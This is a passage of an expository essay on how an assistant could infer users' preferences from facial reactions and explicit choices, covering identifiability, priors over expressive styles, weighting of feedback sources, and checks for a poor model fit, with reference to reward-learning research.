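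Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward delayed by d steps is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the person's impatience. A "naive" person like Alice does not foresee that the doughnuts will become more tempting up close, while a "sophisticated" person like Beth does. The learner jointly infers the person's preference, k, whether they are naive or sophisticated, what they believe, and how random their choices are.

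In one example, the agent picks the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because one of the doughnut trips looks like a lapse. A learner that does not allow for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the café visit to chance.

A probability of 0.59 is not much higher than 0.5, and it depends on the prior, rising if the prior assigns a low probability to people acting at random. Beth's detour is ambiguous too. If a noodle shop further along is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. People who judged the same paths also gave a range of explanations.

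### More reactions do not help with User B

User B, whose reactions to good music look exactly like a typical listener's reactions to bad music, is a harder case than User A. Suppose the assistant starts with a 10% probability that B has this style. After B has heard and liked twenty jazz songs, the assistant puts the probability that B likes jazz at about 10%, and its estimate is the same after two hundred.

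Two explanations remain. Either B has the typical style and dislikes jazz, or B has the unusual style and likes it. They predict the same percentages of smiles, frowns and neutral faces, so every new reaction supports both equally and their odds stay at nine to one.

*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind could single out the right answer. Varying the prior shows the difference. The table gives the learner's belief that the person likes jazz, assuming the person's reactions match their true percentages.

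| Prior on the person's unusual style | User A, 20 songs | User A, 40 songs | User B, 20 songs | User B, 40 songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 81% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.02% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

Any prior above zero eventually gives the right answer for User A, but the final answer for User B is the designer's original guess about how common B's style is. A lasting 10% is still better than the shared model's near-certainty, because one good piece of evidence from elsewhere can overturn the 10% estimate.

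Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result about choices. They consider a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. This user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the options had different success rates. An observer who sees only the choices therefore ends with the same belief about the user's bias that they started with.

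Even when values and expressive style are identifiable, learning them can take many observations. User C's uncomfortable smiles at bad music differ slightly from a typical listener's smiles at good music, so unlimited data would distinguish them. But if the assistant initially gives C's style a 10% probability, it would typically need to see C react to about 92 disliked songs before it assigned the right explanation the same probability as the wrong one.

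### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour just by choosing the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

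Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program for the pair, rules out the strange ones. It does not rule out these three, each of which has a counterpart for faces:

| Explanation of behaviour | Counterpart for a listener's face |
|---|---|
| The person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever they wanted | The listener has no taste in music, and each song just triggers a certain expression |
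| The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do | Every smile means liking and every frown means disliking |
| The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what they do | Every smile means disliking and every frown means liking |

A program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these absurd explanations. A sensible explanation needs more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. So a preference for short programs favours the absurd ones.

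The claim about sensible explanations is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. Another of their results needs much weaker assumptions. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in any explanation, however sensible, leaves the behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel out. The program is barely longer, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

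Nearly the same result holds for expression. If a listener's percentages for liked and disliked music are all swapped relative to the music assistant's shared model, they smile at 10% of the songs they like and 60% of those they dislike. A typical style with one set of tastes and a reversed style with the opposite tastes then predict the same smiles, however many songs and genres the listener hears.

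The rest of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument carries over less well. Their observer has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity. A hierarchical learner can also estimate how common each expressive style is, if it has been trained on data from people whose values were known. A style in which every song triggers its own unrelated expression may be simple to program, but it would be rare in such a sample, so the learner would give it a low prior.

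This avoids the theorem without refuting it, because learning those people's values still requires assumptions. Cui and colleagues assumed that their *Robotaxi* observers wanted money. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. People seem to share the assumption that a smile usually means something good, which works for most people but leads observers to misread the rest.

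Even a learner that assumes the right kind of planner can fail. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount the future hyperbolically, as Alice and Beth do, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their rewards to find the best plan for them.

### What breaks the tie

The learner needs evidence for which the rival explanations make different predictions.

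*Items of differing value* are the least intrusive source of evidence about expressive style. Suppose B likes jazz and dislikes folk. B frowns at 60% of folk songs, a rate that fits B's style better than any typical listener's behavior, and this changes how the assistant interprets B's reactions to jazz. It puts the probability that B likes jazz at 38% after twenty songs of each genre, 94% after sixty and 99.8% after a hundred. To learn this, the assistant has to keep playing folk, which B dislikes. For the mirror-image listener, even a thousand genres would not help.

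*Anchors* help with both listeners. If the assistant knows that B loves certain songs, it needs about four of them to give B's style even odds and about eleven to give it a 99% probability. Filling in just one entry of User A's personal table took around 51 liked songs. The main practical gain from the hierarchy is that choosing among a few known styles is a much smaller task than estimating every percentage from scratch.

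Only some users need to provide anchors. From them, the learner can infer which styles exist and how common they are, and use that as the prior for everyone else. Without any anchors, the tie remains even with data from many users, since a crowd of frowning listeners could be typical people who dislike jazz or people like B who love it.

Context can make one set of values much more probable before a person reacts. Most people are pleased with a surprise gift, so someone who goes still on opening one has probably revealed more about their expressive style than about their opinion of the gift. Human observers are an imperfect model for this reasoning. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that the way people combine faces with situations varies across individuals and emotions.

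*Explicit choices* can turn earlier reactions into anchors. If B says "I love jazz", the assistant can go back to B's frowns during the twenty jazz songs, conclude that they do not mean dislike, and apply this when B hears blues the same evening. How much weight to give such a statement is a separate question.

Biechy and colleagues propose an intervention to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from an option they believe in. The system makes that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one tends to keep choosing it. The test relies on the bias growing with the user's confidence, and it can fail when the user misperceives results at fixed rates, which is closer to how a fixed expressive style works. A music assistant could still experiment by playing songs it expects to be informative, but the listener would have to sit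 through some bad ones.

### Styles missing from the prior

If the designer leaves out a person's style, as in the bottom row of the table about priors, User A is back to 1.5% after twenty songs and 0.02% after forty, the same as with a shared model. A hierarchical learner can be as wrong as a simple one, and its elaborate design may hide the error. Bi and colleagues warn that partial pooling does not correct misspecification, and that a system can do well on average while serving rare users badly.

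The prior will tend to leave out the people who need it. If designers estimate the mix of styles from computer science students in their twenties, facial masking from Parkinson's disease will hardly appear. Designers can reserve some probability for styles they have never seen, such as facial expressions that are unrelated to liking or that reverse the usual pattern. This makes the learner's inferences about typical users slightly less certain. It also makes a reversed pattern possible for every user, so the learner needs anchors or choices to rule it out.

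In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) take a related approach without an explicit model. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data it becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is badly planned or consists of gestures. Their network takes in several examples of behaviour at once, so a version trained on many people's faces might learn by itself that a long run of neutral expressions indicates a muted style. But the guarantee requires people to behave the same way in training and in use, so it doesn't cover someone whose style was missing from the training data.

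Joint inference also assumes that a person's expressive style stays constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning how people deviate from good choices assume that people's behaviour does not change over time. A hierarchical learner could allow style to change slowly, but it would then have to rely on a smaller number of recent reactions.

### Diagnostic groups as a level

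Designers could add a level between the population and the individual, with a different mix of styles for people with Parkinson's, autism or facial palsy. The learner would then start with a better prior for a user who disclosed a diagnosis.

How safe this is depends on identifiability. Suppose half of some group has User A's muted style. For a member with a typical face who dislikes jazz, the assistant starts with the wrong prior, but after twenty songs it is about 99% sure that the person's style is typical. Now suppose half the group has User B's style instead. The assistant ends up giving a 50% chance of loving jazz both to a member who loves it in B's way and to one who dislikes it in the usual way, and further reactions don't change either estimate. The diagnosis alone has determined the answer, which is close to stereotyping.

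Diagnosis may also be the wrong way to divide people, because expressiveness varies so much within diagnostic groups. A learner could instead group people by expressive style, whatever its cause. Bi and colleagues caution that a clustering algorithm will divide even a uniform population into groups, so finding clusters doesn't prove that natural types exist. They also describe *mixed membership*, in which a person belongs partly to several groups. This would suit someone with both a muted face and a late smile better than a single label.

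### Computing the answer

The music example has only four combinations to check. With ten styles and twenty genres that a person may like or dislike, there are about 10.5 million. If the genres are independent given the person's style, the learner can handle each genre separately within each style, which takes 400 calculations per round of reactions. This shortcut fails if liking jazz makes liking blues more likely. Continuous styles and raw video also make the problem much larger.

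Evans and colleagues used small grids of possible values, on which they could compute exact answers. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019) write in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* that the computation needed for inference in large models is a barrier to using them on natural data. They recommend writing such models as programs with random steps and letting general-purpose software do the inference. *MAVRL* (2026) trains a network to approximate the answer, because exact inference from several kinds of feedback is generally intractable. It learns one reward function together with a separate probability model for each kind of feedback. A version with a separate model for each person instead would be close to the learner described here.

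The main obstacle is probably designing the model rather than computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that models like theirs take more conceptual and engineering work at the start, because someone has to describe how values lead to behaviour. For faces, that description would have to include expressive styles that researchers have barely measured.

### Recent models of emotion with individual style

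*Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* found that most users occasionally departed from their own typical expressions. This is roughly what we would expect if each person had their own expressive style, with some random variation.

*Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026) presents a method that matches each new person to people in the training data and stores examples to guide its predictions. The method resembles partial pooling because it relies most on data from people who seem similar. *Test-Time Adaptation with Online Personalized Energy-Based Cache for Fine-Grained Video Expression Recognition* (2026) reports 81.0% accuracy on ten people in a set of pain recordings, compared with 76.1% for the best competing method. Both methods adapt to a person's face but do not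 infer what the person values.

*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) combines the face with the situation and gives the face more weight when it is more expressive. Human observers do this too. When faces were highly expressive, 82% of their judgments were closer to what the face alone suggested than to what the situation did. The rule would partly protect User A, whose still face would get little weight, but it could make things worse for User C, whose smiles are visible and misleading. The method also measures expressiveness separately in each video, so a faint smile from A gets little weight even though it is unusual for A.

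*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that any model that predicts choices from a person's characteristics can be run in reverse to infer those characteristics. An emotion model that includes each person's expressive style should therefore be able to infer that style, as long as the data are sufficient to identify it. No published model seems to have inferred a person's values and expressive style together from spontaneous reactions and checked both against what the person actually wanted.

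## Giving explicit choices priority over reactions

Suppose User B says "I love jazz" after smiling at only two of twenty jazz songs. The music assistant now has a statement and a face that point in opposite directions, and its designers have to decide how much each should count. They could choose one of three policies:

- *Adding* treats the choice as one more piece of evidence alongside the reactions.
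- *Weighting* also combines the two, but gives each source a weight based on how reliable it proved in tests.
- *Overriding* lets a clear choice settle the question, so the assistant ignores reactions on anything the person has already decided.

### Three policies for User A

These policies lead to very different conclusions about User A. Suppose A's choices match A's real liking 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of pressing "like" is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. After twenty jazz songs, the shared expression model has brought the assistant's belief that A likes jazz down to 1.5%. A then presses "like" on some of them. (For weighting, the table assumes that reactions get half weight, which means taking the square root of each reaction's likelihood ratio.)

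| Times A presses "like" | Adding | Weighting | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 12% | 53% | 90% |
| 2 | 55% | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

If the assistant adds the evidence from reactions and choices together, A's choices matter less the longer it watches A. After 200 reactions in the same proportions, A has to press "like" 20 times before the assistant's belief passes 50%. Giving reactions half weight reduces this to 10 presses. If choices override reactions, a single press still gives a belief of 90%.

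Each "like" cancels out about ten of A's reactions, but one choice in ten is a slip that pushes the belief the wrong way. If choices and reactions are simply added together, A has to make a choice on roughly one song in eight to stop the belief from drifting towards dislike, which is more often than most people rate anything.

Giving reactions less weight slows this drift but doesn't reverse it. A lower weight shrinks the evidence from smiles and from neutral faces by the same proportion, so A's neutral faces still outweigh the smiles at any weight above zero.

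Adding evidence from two sources works well if the learner's models of them are right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when two sources are ambiguous in different ways, combining them leaves less ambiguity about a person's values than either source alone. But in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain that the result can be meaningless when one of the models is wrong. Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always picks cake. Any values the learner considers will be very improbable according to one of the two sources, and rescaling these tiny probabilities can produce a meaningless answer. They recommend falling back on a broader range of possible values.

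Their other example shows a problem with overriding. Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, though she has usually booked cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. If her request overrode her past choices, the assistant would book the one-hour flight, but she might be happier saving $3 and flying for two hours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would keep all four flights open until the assistant has checked with her.

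Overriding also makes the assistant more vulnerable to slips by typical listeners. A jazz fan who fits the shared model would typically smile at 12 of 20 songs, look neutral at 6 and frown at 2, which makes the assistant practically certain that they like jazz. If they then press "dislike" by accident, an assistant that adds the press to the other evidence remains practically certain, while one that overrides becomes only 10% confident. But the listener can bring it back to 90% by pressing "like" twice, which is much easier than the 20 presses User A needed. This is probably the best argument for overriding.

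Choices are especially valuable for User B. Under joint inference, B's reactions leave the assistant's belief that B likes jazz at 10%, however many songs it plays. One choice raises that belief to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. With the shared expression model, B would need six choices after twenty songs to raise it above 50%. The same two choices also make the assistant about 90% sure of B's unusual expressive style, but only if it still uses the reactions as evidence of that style after the choices have settled whether B likes jazz.

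### Measuring how reliable each source is

In these examples, the 90% figure for choices is simply an assumption. Researchers often model the reliability of choices with β, the same number that described how directly an agent moved towards its goal. For a choice between jazz and folk,

P(chooses jazz) = e^(β × value of jazz) / [e^(β × value of jazz) + e^(β × value of folk)]

A listener who values jazz one unit more than folk chooses jazz 73% of the time at β = 1, 90% at β = 2.2 and 99.3% at β = 5. A learner might start with equal belief in a one-unit preference for jazz and a one-unit preference for folk. If the listener then taps "folk" by mistake, the learner's belief in the preference for jazz falls from 50% to 27% when it assumes β = 1, but to 0.7% when it assumes β = 5.

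Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examined whether designers should fit β separately to each type of feedback. At the time, many systems used the same β for all of them. The researchers simulated people who demonstrated routes through a grid, compared pairs of routes, or stopped a robot partway. To calibrate β, they had each simulated person give feedback as if they held certain known values, then found the β that made this feedback most probable.

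When the simulated people were very noisy, a fitted β led to much better inferences than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues proved part of the reason. If a person never makes mistakes, their true values remain among the best explanations of their choices at any β. But if they do make a mistake, its probability given their true values shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A designer who can't measure β well is therefore safer guessing low.

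Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism. Under some strong biases, every candidate set of values explained the person's behaviour about equally well or badly, so the learner couldn't single out the right one. A reliability weight for facial expressions would likewise allow for extra noise but not for expressions that follow a different pattern.

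Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was particularly helpful when the system could choose which type of feedback to request.

The researchers acknowledge that this kind of calibration requires people to act on assigned values. A listener can do this with choices by pressing buttons as though they loved jazz, but it would be much harder with reactions, because posed and spontaneous expressions can differ.

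Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of explicit feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of situation is, and comparisons between such descriptions. They used this feedback to train agents in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Adding noise reduced accuracy more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions.

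They also combined all six types, either by averaging them or by giving more weight to those whose models had less uncertainty. For a simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single type. For a walking robot, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

Weighting by certainty could be risky for people with atypical expressions. Several networks trained on typical faces might all wrongly predict that User A dislikes jazz, and the method would treat the prediction as reliable because the networks' outputs match.

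### When a system should obey

A person may also give an order that conflicts with the system's estimate of what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who orders a robot to take an action at each step. The robot estimates the person's values from these orders and can either obey or do what it thinks the person would prefer. They measured

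autonomy advantage = expected reward from the robot's own choice − expected reward from the order

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the person's values, does at least as well in expectation as a robot that always obeys. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

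The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, and still ended up with the full advantage over one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features instead of too few.

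They also found that assuming the wrong β did not change the actions of a robot that used the single most probable explanation of the orders. This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' result, because their learner averaged over all the candidate values, and Milli and colleagues proved that averaging makes a robot sensitive to β.

In one version, the robot began by obeying ten orders. For each one, it checked whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the estimates often led to different actions, its model was probably missing something, so the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when the model was missing features and just as well when it wasn't.

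Milli and colleagues' robot learned from orders, so we can't infer from their results how often a system that reads faces should obey. But the danger they describe applies to User A. After 200 reactions, an assistant with the shared expression model is almost certain that A dislikes jazz. If A asks for jazz, the assistant might play something else and treat this as help. At worst, obeying would mean a few minutes of music that A doesn't enjoy. The assistant can also play the song without deciding what A thinks of jazz in general, since A may have asked for it for a guest.

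### When choices are wrong

Choices, like expressions, can be systematically misleading, though the examples so far have assumed that they are noisy but usually right. Suppose a listener says yes to "Did you like that?" after 95% of the songs they like and 85% of those they dislike. If the assistant assumes a likelihood ratio of 9, after three yeses it will estimate a 99.9% probability that the listener likes that kind of music. With the true ratio, the estimate would be only 58%. Letting this listener's answers override their reactions would make them worse off if their face gave better information.

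*A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research suggesting that people with intellectual disabilities may be prone to agree with a question whatever they think. More demanding questions also make biased answers more likely. But *Questioning the answer* describes research by Rapley and others suggesting that this apparent habit of saying yes may depend as much on how someone asks the question as on the person answering. If so, designers could reduce the bias by changing the question.

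People might also give favourable answers out of politeness. In a 1994 experiment with only about ten people per group, participants rated a computer tutor more highly when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on an identical one next door. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this with 132 participants and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 in both groups. Politeness to a desktop computer is therefore probably not a serious worry, though participants in the new study may have assumed that the two computers shared their answers. The new study also doesn't rule out politeness towards a newer system, such as a voice assistant that sounds hurt.

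Limited options can make a sincere choice misleading. In one simulation by Freedman and colleagues, a person considered only routes that ended at a square called the "goal", because to most people a goal is where you finish. The best of these routes crossed some lava. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so it drew very wrong conclusions about what they valued. A choice in a music app can be similarly misleading if the only button is "skip", since a listener may press it because they dislike a song, heard it an hour ago or need to take a call.

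Some choices don't reflect a firm preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

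This suggests that showing people a choice and asking them to confirm it may catch few errors when the preference is weak, but it doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong. Participants were judging unfamiliar text they had little reason to care about. Someone who has loved jazz for thirty years would surely notice if an app recorded the opposite. Ratings can be inconsistent too. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour that was about equally good, although the system still learned almost as well as it did from simulated ratings.

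People also get tired of choosing. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal to ten adults with paralysis. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 choices. The researchers stopped after 30 minutes, when participants had made about 41 choices and some were severely fatigued. A short questionnaire took about four minutes.

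Someone with alexithymia may find it hard to answer "How did that song make you feel?" but easier to answer "Shall I play it again?", because the second question doesn't require them to name a feeling. This approach seems sensible, but there is little evidence on how reliable such answers are. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting their verdicts only when they can check the result. A listener can judge whether they enjoyed a song, but a patient may not know whether a chatbot's medical advice was correct.

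The interface can also make choices less reliable for the people whose reactions the system already misreads. Parkinson's disease can reduce a person's facial expressions and make a small button hard to hit. If missed buttons lower the accuracy of their choices from 90% to 70%, the likelihood ratio of pressing "like" falls from 9 to 2.3. Larger buttons, voice control and an easy way to undo a choice could prevent many of these errors.

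### The case for reactions

The most practical argument for using reactions is that people make few explicit choices. *UXBench* (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in about 40,000 conversations with an AI assistant and found 10,337 cases of users repeating themselves, 4,773 of users rephrasing a request, and only 65 explicit dislikes. A system that learned only from the dislike button would miss nearly all of these signs.

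A person who repeats a request is still giving an instruction, so the repetition is not quite a reaction in the sense used here. But they aren't rating the previous answer, so the system has to infer what they thought of it and can easily get this wrong. A person with a weak, hoarse voice may repeat a request only because the software misheard it. *UXBench* warns that signals like these are ambiguous.

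Designers can't solve this just by asking more often. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. Systems can instead learn from what users already do, but the results vary. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the feedback implied by users' follow-up messages. Using the content of those messages, such as a request for clarification, improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

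A missing choice, like a missing smile, is not a sign of dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people who give no feedback may still have liked the answer, and that those who do respond are not a random sample. A policy that lets explicit choices override reactions should therefore apply only when someone has made a choice. For everyone else, the assistant still has to rely on their reactions or admit that it doesn't know what they prefer.

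Reactions matter most for people who can't easily make explicit choices. Kumar, Sawhney and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, reviewed 35 papers on tools for measuring whether treatment helps people with intellectual disabilities. Clinicians fill in most of these tools, and the research behind them has left out people who do not speak. Behaviour that carers find challenging, such as shouting or self-injury, can be a way of communicating. A care robot that waited for someone to press a button might keep doing something that distressed them.

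The same behaviour can have other causes, including physical illness. Even when the cause is uncertain, the robot has good reason to stop and get help, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than continuing to distress someone. It has much less reason to treat a calm face as permission to continue.

Whether a movement is a reaction or a choice also depends on the person. If someone who doesn't speak turns their head away to refuse food, that is an explicit choice, even if it looks like a spontaneous movement. A system with this information should treat the head turn like a spoken "no".

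### Asking in ways more people can answer

Better questions can let more people make explicit choices. Shankar and colleagues let participants say or type, in their own words, what they liked or disliked about the robot. This took about six minutes, slightly longer than the questionnaire, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding. A language model then turned remarks such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into rules for the robot.

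This approach relies on a model to interpret what people say, and the model could misread them, though occupational therapists judged the resulting rules to be safe and faithful to participants' preferences. All ten participants were comfortable giving feedback in some form, and on average they scored close to the maximum for communication, so the study doesn't show whether open questions would work for people who have difficulty with language.

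Other studies have adapted questions for such people. In *Assisted Cycling in Non-Ambulant Adults with Cerebral Palsy*, every participant reported on their own experience with help from a caregiver and an interviewer. One person could not reliably use graded scales, so the researchers offered "yes", "no" and "unknown" for questions about fatigue and quality of life. They recommend using simple language and concrete examples, focusing on the present, and checking that the person has understood. They had not formally validated the adapted questions, but they cite evidence that asking people directly reduces mismatches between caregivers' beliefs and the person's experience.

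No single format suits everyone. *Experiences of participation in people with intellectual disability* reports that pictures and read-aloud text helped participants complete a survey, but some found the pictures confusing. *Language interventions for autistic people* describes a survey that people could answer in writing, by uploading audio, video or images, or by calling a researcher. A music assistant could accept a spoken "no", a tap on a picture or a familiar gesture.

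Designers can also check whether the answers depend on how they ask. For someone who tends to say yes, the assistant could show two album covers, ask which one the person wants to hear, and later ask again with the positions swapped. If the person keeps choosing the same album, the assistant has better evidence of what they like, but if they keep choosing the cover on the right, it needs to ask in a different way. This is probably a better test than asking the opposite question, "Did you dislike that?", because people with cognitive limitations find negatively phrased questions harder, so a changed answer might only mean that they were confused.

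## Detecting a poor fit and flagging uncertainty

The assistant can't ask everyone about every song, so it needs some way to tell whose reactions it is probably misreading. A simple method is a confidence threshold, where the assistant acts if it is more than, say, 95% sure and asks otherwise. User A would never get a question this way, because after twenty jazz songs the assistant with the shared expression model is 98.5% sure that A dislikes jazz.

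That figure only compares the model's two answers. Even if A's reactions fit both badly, they can fit one much better than the other. A useful flag therefore has to distinguish three situations.

| Situation | Example | Effect of more reactions |
|---|---|---|
| *Undecided values*: the model fits, but the evidence leaves both answers open | One neutral face from a typical listener, which gives a 38% belief that they like the song | They usually settle the question |
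| *Poor fit*: the reactions are improbable whichever answer is true | User A's sixteen neutral faces | They make the poor fit more obvious but don't correct the answer |
| *Hidden ambiguity*: the reactions fit one answer, but a different expressive style would explain them equally well | User B, whose enjoyment looks exactly like typical dislike | None |

A confidence threshold detects only undecided values.

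### Comparing real reactions with simulated ones

A *posterior predictive check*, a standard tool in Bayesian statistics, tests for poor fit by comparing the real data with data simulated from the model. For User A, the assistant would:

1. Take its current belief, which is 98.5% for dislike and 1.5% for liking.
2. Pick one of these answers at random with those probabilities, and use the shared expression model to simulate twenty reactions.
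3. Repeat this thousands of times and count the neutral faces in each simulated set.
4. Work out how often a simulated set has at least as many neutral faces as A's real one.

A typical person who dislikes the music has a 50% chance of looking neutral during each song. Their chance of looking neutral during sixteen or more songs out of twenty is about 0.6%. For a typical person who likes the music, that chance is about one in 180,000.

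A check can miss a poor fit if its designer chooses the wrong thing to count. A typical person who dislikes the music has about a one-in-three chance of smiling at three or more songs out of twenty, so a check that counted only smiles would not have flagged A as unusual.

The check also doesn't show what A wants, because A looks neutral as often during bad music as during good music. The assistant should therefore move its belief back towards 50% rather than switch to "likes jazz".

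A listener with A's percentages will show sixteen or more neutral faces in twenty only 63% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 listeners are like A, the check would flag about 31 of them, along with at most about six typical listeners. After forty songs, a slightly stricter check (29 or more neutral faces) would catch 91% of the listeners like A. But repeating the check after every song, or counting many different features, will produce more false alarms.

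The same check does much worse with the other two users.

| Listener | Assistant's wrong conclusion | Chance of at least as many neutral faces if the model were right |
|---|---|---|
| User A, 20 liked songs | 98.5% sure of dislike | 0.6% |
| User B, 20 liked songs | Over 99.999% sure of dislike | 59% |
| User C, 10 disliked songs | 99.6% sure of liking | 35% |

No check on reactions to jazz could identify User B. A check could detect User C's mismatch given enough songs, but if it were equally strict, C would have to listen to about 130 disliked songs before the assistant had a 50% chance of detecting it.

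### Lowering confidence when no explanation fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a test of fit into the learning process in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot infers both what a person wants and β, which earlier described how closely people's actions follow their goals. Here β measures the robot's confidence in its own explanation of the person's behavior.

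If one of the robot's possible goals explains the person's movements well, the robot estimates a high β for that goal. If none does, β is low for all of them, and the robot can flag its uncertainty.

In one example, a robot arm learned how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. It could represent three concerns: efficiency, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When a person somewhat clumsily guided the arm close to the table, the robot found the right goal with a moderately high β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a concern the robot could not represent. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β.

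Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could stop and ask, ignore the input and carry on with its task, or keep planning with its updated belief. If β is zero, the input doesn't change that belief, so the robot acts as though the person had done nothing. Bobu and colleagues also warn that one of the robot's goals may explain the input fairly well even if the person wants something else, and the robot will then mistake the mismatch for noise. User B is an extreme case of this.

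Copying the method directly would miss User A too. Suppose the assistant raises each percentage in the shared model to the power β and rescales, so that β = 1 leaves the model unchanged and β = 0 makes all three reactions equally likely. If A dislikes jazz, the β that best fits A's twenty reactions is almost exactly 1. Neutral faces are already the most common reaction to disliked music in the model, and A shows even more of them, so A's reactions don't look random.

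A better version for reactions would add a third explanation, "some other style", under which every possible set of percentages is equally likely. If the assistant first gives this explanation a 10% probability, User A's twenty reactions raise it to 89%. The belief that A likes jazz returns to about 45%, which fairly reflects what the assistant knows. For User B, the probability of "some other style" falls from 10% to 2%.

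### Checking against occasional choices

To detect that it is misreading User B, the assistant can occasionally ask whether B liked a song and compare the answer with its prediction. B's reactions to jazz can't reveal the error, however many the assistant observes. Suppose, as before, that people's choices, including these answers, match their real liking 90% of the time. If the assistant is nearly certain of its predictions and correct, about one answer in ten will contradict them, and three or more out of five will do so only 0.9% of the time. If it is nearly certain but misreading the person, as with Users A, B and C, three or more out of five will contradict its predictions 99% of the time.

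Developers need to make this comparison separately for each person. If the assistant misreads five listeners in a hundred as badly as B, the average agreement between predictions and choices falls only from 90% to 86%. A developer could easily attribute that drop to people pressing the wrong button.

The assistant should also choose the songs at random, since people who volunteer ratings are an unusual sample. Even then, a contradiction doesn't show which source is wrong. Someone who says yes to nearly every question would trigger the same flag. The designer still has to decide how far choices should override reactions.

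### Ambiguous faces and unfamiliar images

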